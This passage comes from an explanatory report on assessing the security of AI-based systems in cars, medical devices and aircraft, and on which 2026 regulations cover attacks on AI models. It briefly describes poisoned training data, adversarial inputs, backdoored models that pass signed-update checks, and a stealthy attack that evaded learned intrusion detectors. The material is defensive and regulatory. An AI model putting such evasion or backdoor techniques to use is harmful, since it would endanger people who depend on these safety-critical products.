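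Testers should know how the defence works and try to get round it. The five learned intrusion detectors in ud din and Ahmed's study flagged between 61% and 99.9% of samples when the attacker sent random, replayed or frozen readings. A test with only those attacks would have made the detectors look useful, but none flagged more than 2.4% of samples from the study's stealthy attack, compared with 1% in normal driving. Outside testers also need enough time and access. A team given a week and no documents may spend the week learning things that a criminal could learn by studying a purchased car for a year.

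### Signs of a weak assessment

The first four signs below draw on Breier and Hou's criteria for reviewing an assessment. The others follow from the attacks on AI models.

- The attackers don't include the car's owner or someone with a spare part on a workbench. Both have unlimited time.
- A security chip, secure boot or a locked debug port counts as proof of safety, with no test result.
- The document lists techniques such as "power analysis" as threats without stating what they would expose or who could come to harm.
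- Nobody has recorded which keys are the same in every car, or checked the debug ports on production units.
- Sensor data counts as trustworthy once it carries a valid signature, so altered signs and infected sensors never appear.
- The supplier's model file has no entry of its own, and nobody can say who trained it or on what data.
- Low scores have no expiry. A new attack on the same chip, or a move of infotainment onto the driving computer, should reopen them.

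For medical devices, a further sign is that the assessment scores the pump, phone and meter only separately, which Elnawawy and colleagues warn against.

### What the law requires in December 2026

Most security rules were written when the main worry was ordinary software. The last column shows whether each rule also covers attacks on an AI model, such as poisoned training data, adversarial inputs or altered weights.

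| Rule | Who must comply | Status | Attacks on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 155 | Vehicle manufacturers in countries that apply it | All new vehicles in the EU since July 2024 | Covered by a general duty, not by name |
| UN Regulation 156 | The same manufacturers, for software updates | The same | Covers delivery of the model, not its behaviour |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of most other connected products | Reporting since September 2026, the rest from December 2027 | Named in the preamble, for high-risk AI |
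| EU AI Act | Makers of many medical devices; cars and aircraft only indirectly | Duties for AI in products from August 2028 | Named in the law |
| US connected-vehicle rule | Carmakers and importers with Chinese or Russian suppliers | Software from model year 2027, hardware from 2030 | Not covered |
| FDA premarket rules | Makers of medical devices that can connect to the internet | Since March 2023 | Named in draft guidance |
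| EASA information-security rules | Aviation companies and authorities | Fully in application since February 2026 | Covered by a general duty, not by name |
| EASA AI guidance | Applicants who want approval for a learned system | Guidance, with detailed specifications proposed in 2025 | Named, but not binding |

**Road vehicles.** Regulation 155 makes cybersecurity a condition for selling a new type of vehicle. The manufacturer must run a security management system, assess the risks, test its protections and keep watching for attacks after the sale. The approval authority also tests a sample of the protections on a real vehicle. Manufacturers usually show compliance by following ISO/SAE 21434. The regulation doesn't prescribe a scoring method.

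Annex 5 of the regulation lists threats that every assessment must consider. Among these, Breier and Hou point to stolen cryptographic keys, leftover debug ports and manipulated hardware. The list also includes false satellite signals and tampering with what a sensor measures, such as by holding a magnet to a gearbox sensor. It doesn't include adversarial patterns or poisoned training data. A manufacturer still has to consider these if they are a real risk to the vehicle, but an assessor who only ticks off Annex 5 wouldn't notice if the manufacturer had left them out. Automotive IQ makes a related complaint that the annex covers false messages in general terms but omits the fact that the standard network in lorries has no way to check who sent a message.

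Regulation 156 requires manufacturers to protect software updates against tampering, record what software each vehicle runs, and check whether an update affects anything the authorities approved. It defines software as data as well as instructions, so new weights for an object detector count as an update. However, a backdoored model can meet all these requirements if the manufacturer has signed it by mistake.

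The United States doesn't apply either regulation, and its road-safety agency's cybersecurity advice for carmakers is voluntary. However, a Department of Commerce rule of January 2025 bans certain communication hardware and automated-driving software with links to China or Russia from passenger vehicles. The ban depends on who controls the supplier, not on how secure the product is. The software ban excludes firmware, and the hardware ban excludes equipment used only for sensing, such as LiDAR. An implant in a LiDAR sensor would therefore fall outside the rule, even if the sensor came from a Chinese company.

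**Other connected products.** The Cyber Resilience Act excludes vehicles, medical devices and certified aviation products that have their own EU rules, but it applies to equipment used with them, such as chargers and plug-in tracking devices, and probably to many small consumer drones. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers must warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product. From 11 December 2027, they must also design products securely and normally supply security updates for at least five years.

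The EU AI Act addresses attacks on AI systems most directly. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have suitable measures against poisoned data, poisoned pretrained models, adversarial inputs and attacks on confidentiality. It sets no maximum success rate for attacks, so manufacturers and assessors will have to agree on what is enough. The 2026 amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The later date applies to AI in regulated products.

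Article 15 of the AI Act would apply to an insulin-dosing model that needs outside approval as a medical device. It doesn't apply directly to cars and aircraft. The European Commission only has to take the article's requirements into account when it writes new vehicle or aviation rules, so selling a car whose object detector has never undergone adversarial testing doesn't breach the Act. In December 2025, the Commission proposed treating medical devices more like cars and aircraft under the Act.

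Since 2023, manufacturers applying to sell a connected medical device in the United States have had to give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) a plan for finding and fixing flaws, evidence of secure development, and a software inventory. The agency can refuse an application without them. Its guidance also recommends a threat model, penetration tests and an analysis of how one attack could harm many patients at once, a kind of widespread harm that per-vehicle risk scores for cars leave out. Draft guidance from January 2025 adds threats to the AI model itself, including poisoned data, model theft and inputs designed to cause a wrong result. Guidance isn't binding, and a device already on sale comes under the premarket rules only when its manufacturer applies to change it.

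**Aviation.** EASA's information-security rules, known as Part-IS, have applied to aircraft designers and manufacturers since October 2025 and to airlines, maintenance companies and air traffic control since February 2026. These organisations must find and manage any security risk that could endanger a flight. The rules cover a maintenance laptop infected with malware, and would cover the computers a company uses to train a landing model. Separate certification rules require large aircraft to withstand deliberate electronic interference with their systems and networks.

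In its 2024 guidance on machine learning, EASA asks applicants to identify the threats that a learned model adds and to show that their protections work. In November 2025 the agency proposed more detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. For now these matter mainly to companies preparing a first application.
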